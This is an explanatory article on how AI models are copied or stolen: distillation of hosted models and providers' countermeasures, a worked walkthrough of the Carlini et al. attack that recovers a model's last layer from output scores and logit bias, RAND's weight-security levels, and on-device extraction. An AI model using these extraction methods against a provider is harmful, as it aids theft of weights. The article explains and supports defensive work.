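Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes this as a fall in the hidden reasoning that distillers extract, so the figure does not show that they collect fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its system's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent.

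OpenAI tested its defences with AI models that adapted their attacks to the target's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. At 0.2 per cent, a million attempts would still succeed about 2,000 times, so OpenAI also has to find and close the accounts responsible. It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

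The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful for training. A provider that suspects the wrong customer would give that customer worse answers. The agencies also want companies to share information with each other, because distillers spread their requests over several services. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already working together against distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

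None of this stops a company from buying records of legitimate customers' conversations. The buyer sends no requests to the model, so the provider has no account of the buyer's to close.

### Calculating the last layer from output scores

Distillation does not reveal the teacher model's parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to calculate some of the true parameters of hosted language models.

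The attack uses the shape of a language model's last layer. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. LLaMA 7B, a public model, computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

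Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. Three prompts, A, B and C, produce the hidden values (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). A word's score for a prompt is the word's first weight times the prompt's first hidden value, plus its second weight times the second hidden value.

| Word | Weights (secret) | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 2, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
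| parcel | 1, 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| cat | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| car | −1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| nobody | 3, −1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The attacker sees only the scores. In every row, the score for C is three times the score for A minus the score for B. For "parcel", this gives 3 × 4 − 5 = 7. For any other prompt, the scores would also be combinations of the scores for A and B, because two hidden values determine all five scores. The attacker therefore learns that the hidden width is 2.

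For a real model, the attacker keeps adding prompts until new ones stop producing independent lists of scores. With Pythia 1.4B, another public model, this happened at 2,048 prompts, which matches its true hidden width. Because computers round the scores, the combinations never match perfectly, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition to separate real differences from rounding errors.

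The score columns for A and B also contain the last layer in a mixed form. For "person", the attacker has 3 and 5 instead of the true weights 2 and 1:

3 = 1 × 2 + 1 × 1

5 = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1

The multipliers (1, 1) and (2, 1) are the secret hidden values for A and B. They are the same in every row, so the attacker is missing only these four numbers to work out all ten weights. More queries would not reveal them, because a model with the mixed weights and suitably changed earlier layers would give exactly the same scores. The attacker therefore recovers the last layer only up to a transformation.

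Hosted services did not return all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely words and let customers add a bonus to any word's score. Suppose a service shows only the top two words. For prompt A, "car" has a score of 0 and does not appear. With a bonus of 10, it appears 6 points above "parcel", so without the bonus it is 4 points below. Repeating this for every word gives all the scores relative to one another, which is enough for the attack.

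OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five of its models in early 2024 and confirmed the hidden widths they found.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
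| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper states that extracting the last layer worked on all five models, but the notes to its results show that the researchers did not attempt it on the last three, to keep those weights secure. For ada and babbage, the extracted weights almost equalled the originals after the researchers used the true weights to undo the transformation. They then deleted the data.

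OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, for example, not letting customers use bonuses and see probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing bonuses would prevent the attack, but some customers use them to control what a model writes.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 131 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it, because those contain nonlinear steps that simple linear algebra cannot undo. The query methods that recover small ReLU networks do not help, since they require changing the input by tiny amounts and a prompt can only be changed by whole tokens.

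### Stealing the complete weights from a data centre

Someone who wants every parameter of a hosted model has to access the provider's own copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, covers 38 kinds of attack that could provide this access, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing or threatening employees, tampering with suppliers' products and entering the building.

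RAND also defined five security levels according to the attackers that a provider could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hackers.
5. The top-priority operations of those same states.

Nevo and colleagues concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would require much more investment. Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and watching for disloyal employees.

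Providers have since added protections. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such limits help because the weight files are large and slow to send out. A thief who compresses the weights heavily to save time will probably lose some precision and end up with a functional copy rather than an exact one.

OpenAI introduced tighter access controls and encrypted checkpoints with GPT-6 Astra, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Encryption protects it only in storage, as with an encrypted model file on a phone. Server hardware offers more protection while the model is running, such as the isolation built into NVIDIA's Hopper cards. Flaws in graphics memory could still expose a model on a server that several customers share.

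### Device and cloud compared

| | Extraction from a device | Distillation of a hosted model | Theft from a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker obtains | All parameters from a readable file or memory; so far only small parts from physical signals | A functional copy of some abilities, but no original parameters | All parameters |
| Access needed | The app or the device | Customer accounts, or records of other people's conversations | A break-in or an insider |
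| Cost | Almost nothing for a plain file; hours or weeks of skilled work for a protected app | Up to millions of requests, plus training the student | Probably high, and hardest to estimate |
| Chance of detection | Low, unless the copy appears in a public product | High for large campaigns, low for bought conversations | Depends on how closely the provider monitors staff, systems and outgoing data |
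| Can the owner cut off access? | No, the attacker keeps the file | Yes, but not to answers already collected | Yes, but not to a copy that has left |
| Value | Often low, because many models are public | High, though the student may be weaker than the teacher | Highest, since the thief gets the provider's best model |

A provider that can see the requests used for distillation has many opportunities to notice and interrupt the attack, while someone who copies a model file from their own phone needs to succeed only once.

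### Models that blur the line

The comparison depends on the most valuable models staying in data centres, which is becoming less true as phones run larger language models. If such a model is private, customers can try to extract a much more valuable set of parameters from their phones. An attacker who controls the phone may also see every output score, whereas Carlini and colleagues knew of no hosted service that provided them all.

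When a company distils its hosted model into a smaller version for phones, anyone who extracts that version gets some of the hosted model's abilities without needing an account. They can also train the copy further and run it without the filters that the provider applies to requests and answers on its servers.

Closing a user's account has little effect on a system that already runs elsewhere. According to unwire.hk, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used models on local computers, so it would keep working if Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

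Extraction is unnecessary when a model's weights are open. Many leading Chinese models are available to download, so any abilities their developers took from a closed American model are available too. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so Thinking Machines could have run it on its own computers, leaving Moonshot with no requests to monitor.
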